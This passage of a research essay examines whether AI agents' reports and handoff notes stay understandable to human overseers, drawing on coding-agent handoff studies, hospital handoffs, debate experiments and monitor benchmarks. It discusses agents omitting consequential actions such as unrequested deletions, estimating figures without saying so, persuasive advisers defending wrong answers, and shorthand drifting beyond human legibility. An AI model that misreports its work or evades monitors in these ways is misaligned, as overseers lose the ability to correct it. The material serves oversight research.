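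Olmo Think may have been under a weaker form of the same pressure, since its responses during training could not exceed about 32,000 tokens and its reasoning often ran long. It could also have picked up dense wording from other companies' models, because its developers first trained it to imitate those models' written reasoning. Olmo Instruct branched off from an early version of Olmo Think, and both then had reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, so the order from base to Instruct to Think is not a sequence of training stages. The trend within the family therefore doesn't isolate any single cause.

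Pressure to be brief can also help readers. The Olmo developers argue that shorter responses are easier to read and understand, and in informal tests they almost always preferred the version of Olmo Instruct trained for brevity. A model can shorten a report by leaving out a paragraph the reader doesn't need, or by removing the small words that hold its sentences together. A penalty based only on token count rewards both equally, which is presumably why Anthropic, in its suggested instruction, asks models to cut unneeded content and warns them against dropping those words.

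The formula for drift would also apply to coined labels, as long as the program that scores the answer accepts them. A label 10 tokens shorter than the description it replaces would rise from half of all uses to 92% with λ at only 0.01, the same shift that a one-token saving produces at 0.1. Clark and colleagues did not test labels, but a similar experiment could, by letting the model choose between a name from its notes and a description.

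### Reports written from a growing collection of notes

An agent may also write more densely because it has more to report. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits long research tasks between two agents. The first searches the web, saves its sources and writes notes on them. The second writes the report one section at a time from the saved sources and notes, and cannot do further searches.

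On ten tasks, Zhu and colleagues gave the first agent 3, 5 or 10 rounds to build the collection. A judge model scored each report against a reference report, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good.

| Rounds of research | Sources saved | Length of report, characters | Comprehensiveness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6 | 21,306 | 49.72 | 51.43 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 25,095 | 51.96 | 51.93 |
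| 10 | 38.8 | 29,245 | 52.31 | 51.66 |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in readability between 5 and 10 rounds to a denser, more technical style. A second pass, which told the model to reduce jargon, define technical terms and add context, raised readability to 51.92 and barely changed comprehensiveness. But the drop and the recovery were each only about a quarter of a point on ten tasks, and readability was still higher after 10 rounds than after 3. The averages alone are too close to show that readability fell or that rephrasing restored it.

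Readability fell more on a task that asked for a comparison of the world's top ten insurance companies, from 59.32 to 55.49 and then to 54.79 as the collection grew. The final report listed the companies' financial strength in terms such as "Solvency II 209%" and "LICAT ~137%". A reader could look these terms up, but would still have to learn several national rules before comparing the companies. The second agent's checklist already included an instruction to avoid unexplained abbreviations.

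A separate benchmark of business questions provides further evidence that thorough reports can be badly written. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system beat a reference report on comprehensiveness in all 20 questions, but on writing quality it won only 20% of the comparisons and lost 38%. Zhu and colleagues attribute the weak writing scores to its heavy use of technical terms and citations. A model judged these reports too, so the scores are weak evidence of how long a person would have needed to read them.

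### What rewording cannot repair

Dense wording and missing information often occur in the same phrase. In one of the coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra told the developer that the most important problem it had not fixed was "the existing xfailed lazy-intermediate Lookup behavior". "Xfailed" is jargon for a test that programmers expect to fail. An editor could replace that word and break up the string of words around it, but would need to know the code or see the record of the work to explain what "lazy-intermediate" means here.

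Jiang and colleagues' rewriting model could replace a label with what it stood for because it had the full record. A translation program, which lacks that record, could translate "R07" into Japanese and back and still return "R07". An editor without the record might even make the text worse by replacing an obscure phrase with a smooth one that has the wrong meaning.

The shop owner's report about F2, B-long and K has short dependencies, no relative clauses and no stacks of ordinary nouns, so it would score well on most of Clark and colleagues' measures.

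Researchers could separate the effects of dense wording and undefined labels by writing four versions of the same report, with one, the other, both or neither. They could then time readers and ask them what the agent had done. Jiang and colleagues' annotators took longer over reports that most of them failed, but those reports may have been both densely worded and full of labels, so the reading times cannot show how much each contributed.

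## Handoffs in which the receiver must act on the report

What readers do next also shows whether a report worked. If the shop owner reads "K wiped" and then restores the customers' saved baskets from a backup, they understood the message well enough. Researchers have studied such messages in hospital handoffs, in which a doctor finishing a shift gives a colleague information about each patient and responsibility for their care. More recently, researchers have interrupted coding agents and measured how well another agent continues the job.

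### Doctors at the end of a shift

For *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) interviewed interns (doctors in their first year of training) at a children's hospital in Chicago. One of the researchers, Boaz Keysar, had earlier studied how people overestimate how well they convey the meaning of ambiguous sentences. After a handoff, the outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would list as the most important information about each patient, and why it mattered. The incoming intern then made the list. The 52 interviews covered 72 patients.

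UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes handoffs between interns under good conditions. The interns met for 10 to 15 minutes in a room set aside for the purpose, with more experienced doctors supervising. Even so, the most important item was not communicated 60% of the time, although the outgoing intern believed that it had been. The interns also disagreed about the reasons behind 60% of the items, yet both sides rated their handoffs highly.

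The interns successfully communicated 65% of tasks and 69% of advice about what might happen, but only 38% of facts to know. An agent's overseer might likewise remember "Restore the baskets from last night's backup" better than a statement that the baskets are gone.

The 60% figure may include cases in which the incoming intern knew the item but thought another one mattered more, because both interns could consult the written handoff during the interviews. A report can fail in this way even if every word is clear, for example by mentioning the deleted baskets in the middle of a long list of edits.

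More experience may not solve the problem. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) compared what 30 doctors in Geneva said when handing over simulated patients with a list of essentials that three senior doctors had agreed on. On average, the doctors passed on 52% of the essentials, and only 37% of what they said was on the list. Supervisors, who averaged 6.5 more years of experience than residents (doctors still in training), did no better.

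Nurses describe similar problems. In *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*, nurses who receive patients after surgery said they often heard details they found irrelevant or unintelligible. In *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*, dialysis staff said they left out some information because the next team already knew the patients. Wu and Keysar's directors made a similar mistake with partners who knew most of the names.

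### The five parts of I-PASS

I-PASS is a training program for handoffs, named after the five parts each handoff should contain. The table compares these parts with what the shop owner would need from the agent.

| Part | In a hospital | For the shop owner |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Whether the patient is stable | Whether customers can pay now |
| Patient summary | Why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current plan | What caused the logouts and what the agent changed |
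| Action list | Tasks for the next doctor | "Restore the saved baskets from last night's backup." |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might go wrong, and what to do if it does | "If customers still get logged out, undo the change to the payment page." |
| Synthesis by the receiver | The incoming doctor sums up what they heard, and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes | Nothing, if the agent only sends a report |

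The requirements Jiang and colleagues gave their agents cover the first three parts fairly well but omit contingency plans, which agents could easily add. A written report cannot contain the receiver's summary, which only the receiver can supply.

That summary can expose a misunderstanding the receiver has not noticed. All 30 doctors in Geneva asked questions when they received patients, but only one summed up what they had heard, and did so for only one patient. The shop owner who thinks F2 is a key on the keyboard sees no reason to ask a question, but a summary in their own words would reveal the mistake. Repeating the agent's words would not, because the owner could write back "F2 was the cause" and still be thinking of the key.

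An agent could ask its overseer to briefly summarize the report before approving something important. This takes some of the time the overseer saved by delegating, so it makes more sense for a deletion than for a routine fix. Having a fresh copy of the model summarize the draft would find some gaps earlier, but it would not show what the overseer understood.

### Whether better handoffs reduced harm

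Amy Starmer and colleagues tested I-PASS on children's wards in nine hospitals in the United States and Canada in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). They measured errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, and then measured errors again over the same six months a year later. The hospitals started in three waves. Research nurses searched patients' records and collected reports from staff. Two doctors then decided whether each incident was an error and whether it had caused harm, without knowing if it came from before or after the training.

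| Events per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Harm that an error caused | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23% and the harm they caused fell by 30%. The change in harm that involved no error could be due to chance. This pattern supports the researchers' explanation that better handoffs reduced errors, since better handoffs should not prevent harm that involves no error, whereas a general decline in reporting would probably have lowered all three rates. Adding the summaries did not noticeably lengthen spoken handoffs, which took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

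The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the program, so something else may have changed at the same time. One hospital, where errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, had a large influence on the result. Without it, the overall reduction would be about 17%. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six, so a hospital that measured only the content of its handoffs could not have told whether its patients had benefited.

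The trial also can't show how much the receiver's summary contributed, because I-PASS combined it with a two-hour workshop, role-playing, new written forms, and feedback from senior doctors who watched handoffs. A developer who copied only the five headings into an agent's instructions would be using a small part of what the hospitals tested.

A later study extended the program to 32 hospitals and to doctors who treat adults. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues) found that the share of handoffs in which the receiver gave a good summary rose from 31% to 83%, and that reports of harm from poor handoffs fell by 47%. The fall in harm is weaker evidence than the earlier trial because the counts came from the doctors who were using the program. Each month, the researchers asked residents to estimate how many patients a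 problematic handoff had harmed, and 58.6% responded (Landrigan, 2024, *Mentored Implementation of I-PASS for Better Handoffs and Safer Care*).

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handoffs and found that eight of nine handoff elements had improved after 18 months. Readmissions and urinary infections, among other outcomes, did not change significantly. Many things besides a handoff affect whether a patient returns to hospital, so this result doesn't show that the improved notes were useless. Judging a message by its results requires choosing results that the message could plausibly change.

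### Coding agents that take over unfinished work

Software tasks avoid some of this difficulty, because researchers can stop an agent, copy its files, and give different messages to successors starting from the same point. KC and Budathoki (2026) did this in *Handoff Debt*, using 75 of the longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the collection of Python problems that Xu and colleagues also used. Their first agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. They interrupted it after it first changed the program, after it first got a test result following a change, and after it first made a change following a failed test. Some runs never reached the last point, so there were 181 interruptions in total.

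Every successor received the original task and the partly edited files. Three of the four versions added something about the earlier work:

- the full record of what the first agent had done and seen
- a summary in ordinary prose
- structured notes with fixed fields

A program filled in some of the fixed fields, such as the files changed, the last test command, and its result. A copy of the first agent's model wrote the rest, including what the first agent had done, what remained uncertain, what the successor might need to undo, and what to do next.

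The table shows how often the successor ended with a working solution, followed by the median number of events. An event is one action by the model or one output from a tool.

| What the successor received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Files and full record | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
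| Files and prose summary | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Knowing what had already happened saved every successor a lot of work. With either kind of notes, successors also read 42% to 63% fewer tokens in total, not counting the tokens used to write the notes. The effect on success was smaller, and the improvements from notes could be due to chance for Qwen and Gemma, but not for Devstral.

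Much of Devstral's improvement came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 cases, the first agent's files already contained a working solution when KC and Budathoki interrupted it. Devstral ended with a working solution in 17 more cases with the prose summary than with the files alone, and 13 of those 17 were among the 61. On the 110 tasks that still needed work, the summary led to only three more working solutions. Overseers also have to decide whether a task needs more work, so a message that helps them do so is useful, even if it doesn't help anyone finish the task.

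Neither kind of notes was consistently better. In one task, only the successor with structured notes succeeded, because the notes named the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first agent's partial fix. In another, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the fix had passed its tests. The successor using them failed, while those with the prose summary or the full record succeeded. Fixed headings prompt the writer to cover certain topics but don't ensure that it covers them clearly.

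### When less information leads to better work

In *Handoff Debt*, a successor with the full record always did better than one with only the files. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) found an exception. It examined switching models mid-task, which users do to get a stronger model when the first one is struggling or a cheaper one when the hard part seems to be over. The experiments paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, and ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the switch at seven different points.

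The successor always kept the edited files. It also received the full record, a summary by the first model, a summary that it wrote itself from the record, or nothing more than a note that another agent had worked on the task. Ganz and colleagues measured how much of the stronger model's advantage each handoff preserved:

**recovery = (success after the handoff − success of the weaker model alone) / (success of the stronger model alone − success of the weaker model alone)**

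If the weaker model solves 60% of tasks alone, the stronger one solves 80%, and the pair solves 70%, recovery is 50%.

| What the successor received with the files | Claude, weaker to stronger | GPT, weaker to stronger | Claude, stronger to weaker | GPT, stronger to weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the successor | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
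| Nothing about the earlier work | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

When a weaker model took over from a stronger one, it did worst if it received no account of the earlier work. A stronger model taking over from a weaker one did best with no account, although for Claude the advantage over receiving the first model's summary could be due to chance. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over from Luna with the full record of Luna's work, it solved 67.5% of the tasks in an average of 17 steps, including Luna's. Without the record, it solved 79.7% in an average of 25 steps, again including Luna's.

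The record was also expensive because the successor had to process it at every step. When Claude Opus 4.7 took over with Haiku's full record, a task cost $1.61 on average. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 on average, including the cost of Haiku's attempt, and solved more tasks.

Ganz and colleagues suggest that a stronger model may become anchored to a weaker one's mistakes. They did not test this directly, but it would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did less work and got worse results. If so, the successor trusted the record too much rather than failing to understand it. An overseer could likewise accept a wrong diagnosis from a clear report and stop looking. Because misplaced trust also saves steps, the number of steps saved is a poor measure of a handoff on its own.

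When Ganz and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.7 that a different model had done the earlier work, its success rate rose only slightly, from 69.3% to 70.5%. The harm may also depend on the task. On difficult questions that required searching the web, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96% of its advantage when given Luna's full record, though Ganz and colleagues did not test the other kinds of handoff on these questions.

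### A successor agent as a substitute for an overseer

Experiments with successor agents are much cheaper than experiments with people, and a program can check the result. But notes that work for a successor may not work for an overseer, for several reasons.

A successor can look for what the message leaves out. In Handoff Debt, successors with no message still reached a working solution in 34% to 46% of cases. If a note says "Applied B-long from the notes", an agent with access to the notes can find B-long in a few seconds. The shop owner may not have the notes, or may not know how to read the code. Both studies partly account for this by including a version with only the files, so the difference in success measures what the message adds, but only for a reader who can search.

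Agents can also read more than people will. In Handoff Debt, the median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the full record and about 10,000 with either kind of notes, and every successor did best with the full record. An overseer who delegated the task to save time would probably prefer the notes. The format that ranks highest by agents' success could therefore be the one people are least likely to read.

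A successor may share the writer's habits, especially if both use the same model, and so understand phrases that would puzzle a person. The evidence for this is mixed. Notes from a Qwen agent saved the Qwen successor 44% to 46% of its events, more than they saved Gemma or Devstral. But when KC and Budathoki tested Devstral on work left by different agents, the prose summary saved it 23% of its events after another Devstral agent, 21% after Gemma and 30% after Qwen. The comparison is imperfect because the agents left different kinds of unfinished work, but it does not suggest that Devstral understood its own notes best.

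A successor has to finish the program, while an overseer may have to decide whether to accept a change, ask for another or stop the agent. KC and Budathoki acknowledge that passing tests does not measure usefulness to people. A doctor taking over a ward is in some ways closer to the successor than to the shop owner, because the doctor has the training and records to investigate further.

A better substitute for the overseer would see only what the overseer sees. Researchers could give a model from another family only the overseer's earlier messages and the report, ask it to make the overseer's decision, and compare that with its decision after reading the full record. Jiang and colleagues used a similar reader model, but this one would have to choose an action. People would still have to make some of the same decisions to show whether the model's choices predict theirs.

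### Shorthand between agents

If agents mostly write for other agents, their messages might become unreadable to people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists communication between agents "that drifts beyond human legibility" as a concern for human oversight, separate from hidden coordination. Agents that hide a message would make the text look normal, whereas shorthand can develop without any attempt to conceal.

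Such shorthand could even develop because agents judge their readers correctly. "R07" was a poor choice for the overseer, but the short label is better for a successor that can search the literature index, because it will identify the paper almost every time. The label becomes a problem when a person has to inspect the message, or when the successor copies the label into its own report.

The indirect evidence for this concern is mixed. Many coined labels come from agents' own notes, and the models in Jones and colleagues' reference game did better with each other than with people. But the pairs of models in Zeng and colleagues' game barely shortened their descriptions, and KC and Budathoki's published example of structured notes is in plain English that a programmer could follow.

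The two handoff studies can't settle the question. Each run had only one handoff, so shorthand couldn't build up from one agent to the next, and nobody tested whether people could understand the notes. A direct test would pass a long project through many agents and check at regular intervals whether people understand the notes. If the agents kept succeeding while people understood less and less, the notes would have drifted as Reid and colleagues describe.

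## Studies of overseers who lack the agent's information

An agent that takes over unfinished work can search the files when a note is unclear. A person who receives an unclear report could do the same, or ask the agent what it meant. How much an unclear report weakens oversight therefore depends on what overseers look at and whether they notice what they haven't understood.

### How developers check agents' work

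Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at least once a week. Most had programmed for seven years or more, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, worked out a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched the agent work. Afterwards they reviewed the result, but there was often too much to read, so many of them took shortcuts:

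- They judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary rather than lazy, but an agent's plan is a poor guide to what it does. In the real coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed, agents never carried out about 28% of the steps they had planned.

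Overseers' trust in a model on unfamiliar subjects may matter most when they can't understand its report. One developer described having to trust the model about a software library they had never used. The shop owner could likewise trust "B-long", assuming it is a technical term that experts know, when only the agent knows it.

Unlike those who took shortcuts, one developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how the code worked. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to review than the long tasks newer agents can handle.

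Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four engineers use a coding agent to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. All four put the most effort into the planning stage, though one only skimmed the conversation to save time. While the agent worked, two looked around the room, and another said of the output, "I'm not reading all of that". They then checked the finished spreadsheet and mostly ignored the code. Right afterwards, when they could no longer look at the code, none of them knew how many functions it contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

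The number of functions rarely matters, and four people are too few for a meaningful percentage. Checking the spreadsheet was sensible, and it led one engineer to notice inconsistencies and have the agent fix them. But it would not have revealed a problem outside the spreadsheet. For those problems, an overseer has to rely on the report or a record of the agent's steps.

### Whether a record of the steps helps

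In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a record helps people catch errors, in three studies with 12 people each. The agent, Magentic-UI, uses a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action, screenshots and a final summary.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent along the way. One of nine attempts to order a pizza had the wrong outcome, as did five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers. The hardest task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right figure.

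The second study tested three shorter summaries of finished work. Participants could still open the full record.

| Summary | What it shows | Right verdict when the agent was wrong | Right verdict when the agent was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | A short explanation with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
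| Specification | Each requirement of the task, and each assumption the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible series of steps can hide a mistake in one of them, and the flowchart drew the most attention to the series as a whole. The list of assumptions instead drew attention to choices that the participant might have made differently.

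In the third study, the researchers compared the ordinary display with a new one that added the requirements and assumptions to the full record and linked each to its evidence. Participants gave the right verdict in 37 of 48 cases with the new display and 35 of 48 with the ordinary one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. They spent less time on the errors they caught, averaging 230 seconds instead of 271, though this difference could be due to chance.

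The new display also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. Their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6 for the old display. The researchers prepared the display by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed it was. A green check mark is easy to understand, and it makes a false claim more convincing. Clearer reports could have the same effect unless someone also checks that they are faithful.

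### The chance of catching a problem

Bansal and colleagues list five things an agent has to convey to its user: what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, whether its actions had side effects, and whether it achieved the goal. They also warn against conveying too much. In one of their examples, an agent that manages social media accounts sends dozens of updates a day, and the user overlooks one about a post that the agent had moved to the same time as a sensitive industry event.

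An overseer can therefore miss a problem at several points. A simple model puts them together:

**chance of catching a problem = m·u·q + (1 − m·u)·a**

Here m is the chance that the report mentions the problem, u is the chance that the overseer understands the mention, and q is the chance that the overseer then follows it up. If the report doesn't mention the problem, or the overseer doesn't understand the mention, the overseer can still catch the problem by asking about it unprompted, with probability a. The numbers in the table are invented, and q is 0.9 throughout.

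| Situation | m | u | a | Chance of catching the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 |
| The overseer understands more mentions | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| The report mentions every problem | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Both improvements | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| The overseer asks twice as often | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.41 |

The model multiplies completeness (m) by intelligibility (u), so improving either one helps more when the other is high. If a developer makes an agent disclose every problem but readers understand the disclosures only half the time, the gain is a third of the 48 points that would come from improving both. To raise the chance from 0.34 to 0.53 through questions alone, the overseer would have to ask unprompted about 37% of the time.

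The model treats a mention that the overseer doesn't understand as if it were absent, which is often wrong. "K wiped" might worry the shop owner enough to ask what K is. "Cause was F2" might not, if they think F2 is a key on the keyboard. Let b be the chance that an overseer asks about a mention they have not understood:

**chance = m·u·q + m·(1 − u)·b + (1 − m)·a**

Raising u from 0.5 to 0.9 improves the chance from 0.46 to 0.56 if b is 0.5, and from 0.31 to 0.53 if b is zero. If b equals q, unclear reports take up the overseer's time but don't cause them to miss more problems. A label that is obviously meaningless may therefore do less harm than one the reader misinterprets.

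None of these studies measures b for agents' reports. Keysar and Henly's listeners were as confident when they misunderstood a sentence as when they understood it, which suggests that b may be low for phrases that seem to make sense.

### Judges who have not read the source

In the standard scalable oversight experiment, an expert reads a long story, and a judge who has not read it must choose between two answers to a question about it. In a debate, two experts argue for opposite answers. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers assign this expert the wrong answer half the time.

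The first results were discouraging. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words. Some judges also saw quotations from the story and an argument for each answer, while others saw only the quotations. The quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, which didn't help either.

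Debate began to help in later experiments, which let the exchange run longer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), most of the human experts came from a university debating team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts. In both studies, software marked genuine quotations so that the judge could rely on them.

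| Study | Experts | Judges | Correct with debate | Correct with one adviser | Correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The second row is an exception partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. When arguing for a wrong answer, it fooled judges 13% of the time, while human advisers fooled them 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse as a single adviser became more persuasive, but better as debaters became more persuasive. The models in these studies are now very old, and current ones are probably more persuasive.

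Some of the benefit of debate may come from hearing both sides, whereas an agent's report normally presents only one. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a judge was right on 65.7% of the hard questions after a debate, 62.0% after it read two separate cases, one for each answer, and 56.7% after it heard one adviser.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with models as judges. Debate beat the single adviser on all of them. But judges did clearly better with debate than with no help only when the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. When everyone had the same information, debate helped slightly or not at all. An agent's overseer usually lacks information that the agent has, so the tasks with a hidden text are more relevant to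 agents' reports than the others.

Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser choose which answer to defend, as an agent does when it reports what it believes. Judges were then equally convinced whether the adviser was right or wrong, but they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice in a debate.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) contains a similar finding for people who talked with language models. The models persuaded people who were unsure of the answer of falsehoods as easily as of truths, but arguments for a falsehood were relatively less successful with people already confident of the truth. Someone who has seen none of an agent's work has little reason to be confident about what happened, so they may be less protected against false claims in its report.

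Researchers have also begun to train models with debate, using the judge's verdict as the reward, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

Unlike agents' reports, the experts' arguments in the story experiments were in ordinary English and about events anyone could follow, so the judges' main difficulty was deciding whom to believe. Debate might also make reports more intelligible, because an opponent who wanted to expose the agent would have reason to tell the shop owner that K means the saved baskets. But the opponent might instead add labels of its own, and none of these experiments tested what happens when the judge can't interpret the arguments.

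### People who see only one part of the work

Ought, a research organization, studied people who lacked most of the context for a task. In its relay experiments, each person worked on a problem for a few minutes before handing it to the next, who had only the earlier participants' notes. A good idea could be lost if the person who had it wrote notes that no one else could follow.

In 2020, William Saunders and others at Ought tried a related approach in which each judge saw only one step of an argument and the researchers combined the verdicts. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that the judges could flag some invalid arguments, but that their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

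The method assumes that a judge can understand each step without reading the others. Research on decontextualization suggests that this is hard to achieve in technical writing. Small steps are quicker to read, but each may depend on something the judge has not seen.

### Questions to the agent

The main objection to worrying about unclear reports is that an overseer can ask the agent questions, which it can usually answer. In the CTXGAP study, agents answered 93.6% of questions correctly when researchers asked them directly.

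Asking works well for a label like R07 because the reader can see that something is missing. It works less well when nothing in the report prompts a question. The shop owner won't ask about the saved baskets if the report doesn't mention them, and three of the six aquarium participants whose agent had estimated a price didn't know there was anything to ask about.

Overseers can partly avoid this problem by asking standard questions, such as "Did you delete or change anything I didn't ask you to?", which don't require them to suspect a particular deletion. But standard questions cover only the kinds of problem that someone has thought of in advance, and an overseer who asks them every time might as well put them in the agent's instructions.

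Michael and colleagues examined the cases that judges got wrong. In 52% of those with a single adviser, the judge's questions failed to get the key evidence out of an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. Careful questioning succeeded in some other cases. Half of the advisers were deliberately defending a wrong answer. Most agents do not do this, so the experiment overstates how hard it is to question an ordinary agent. It is a better guide to questioning an agent that is mistaken and persuasive, or one that is hiding something.

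The agent's reply also has to be intelligible. If the owner asks what K is and the agent answers "the store S3 reads from", the owner has to ask another question.

### A second model that reads the record

An overseer could instead have another model read the full record and point out anything important, so the overseer would not need to know what to ask. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark for such monitors. The monitor has to find consequential choices that the agent did not bring to the user's attention, such as an assumption made when the instructions were incomplete or a departure from the user's request. It also has to locate the evidence so that the user can check the finding.

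Such a monitor could help the shop owner a great deal. Yang and colleagues' detector, which works similarly, found most of the false claims that people had marked. But the owner would have to trust the monitor, and if it shares the agent's blind spots, the two may agree because they make the same mistake. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when their answers were similar. That confidence is reasonable only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

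The record may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what they do.

The overseer must be able to understand the monitor's warnings as well as trust them. The monitor has read the same notes and tool outputs as the agent, so it too might use "K" without explaining it, as in "K wiped without a request". Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the monitor finds 90% of problems, and the overseer understands half of its warnings and follows up 90% of those. The overseer would then catch only about 40% of the problems through the monitor.

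Developers could reduce this risk by using one model to read the record and write the warning, and another, shown only what the overseer has seen, to check whether the warning makes sense. Jiang and colleagues' reader model does this kind of check for reports.

### Checks that rely less on the agent's explanation

The methods for judging a more capable model differ in how much the judge has to understand.

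| Method | What the judge has to understand | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to one adviser | The adviser's claims and answers | The judge knows what to ask |
| Debate | Both sides, at least on the point where they disagree | One side argues for the truth |
| Judging one step at a time | Each step without the others | A bad argument contains a step that looks bad by itself |
| Interactive proof with a human checker | The claim, and how to carry out each check | Each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim |
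| Rewinding | Any single fact that a program asks a person to confirm | The model remembers nothing from before the rewind |

In an interactive proof, a powerful prover makes a claim and a weaker verifier tests it with checks that a false claim is likely to fail. Prover-verifier games train models using the same two roles. Computer scientists usually assume the verifier is a program that never makes mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues replace it with a person who sometimes makes them.

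In one example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organizer picks one of the schedule's requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a single check has at least a 5% chance of finding a violation. Each check that passes counts as evidence for the claim. The organizer accepts the claim once there is enough evidence and rejects it as soon as a check fails. Questions that only ask for clarification can help the organizer choose the next check, but they don't count as evidence. By this standard, asking "What is K?" makes the agent's claim intelligible but doesn't test whether it is true.

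More checks catch more false claims but also increase the risk of rejecting true ones. If a false claim would fail at least a tenth of all possible checks, the chance that it passes 29 random checks is at most 0.9 to the power of 29, or about 5%. But if the overseer makes a mistake on 2% of checks, and each mistake makes a true claim fail, the chance that a true claim passes all 29 is 0.98 to the power of 29, or about 56%. The overseer would make more mistakes on checks that are hard to follow. Zhang and colleagues show that several small checks can be safer than one large one, but only if each is easy enough to offset the added risk of mistakes from having more checks. They tested their approach only with models in both roles, so they did not measure how often people make mistakes.

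The shop owner can use this idea without knowing anything about F2. If the agent claims that customers stay logged in at checkout, the owner can make test purchases with randomly chosen payment methods. These purchases would not reveal the deleted baskets, because the agent made no claim about them that the owner could understand.

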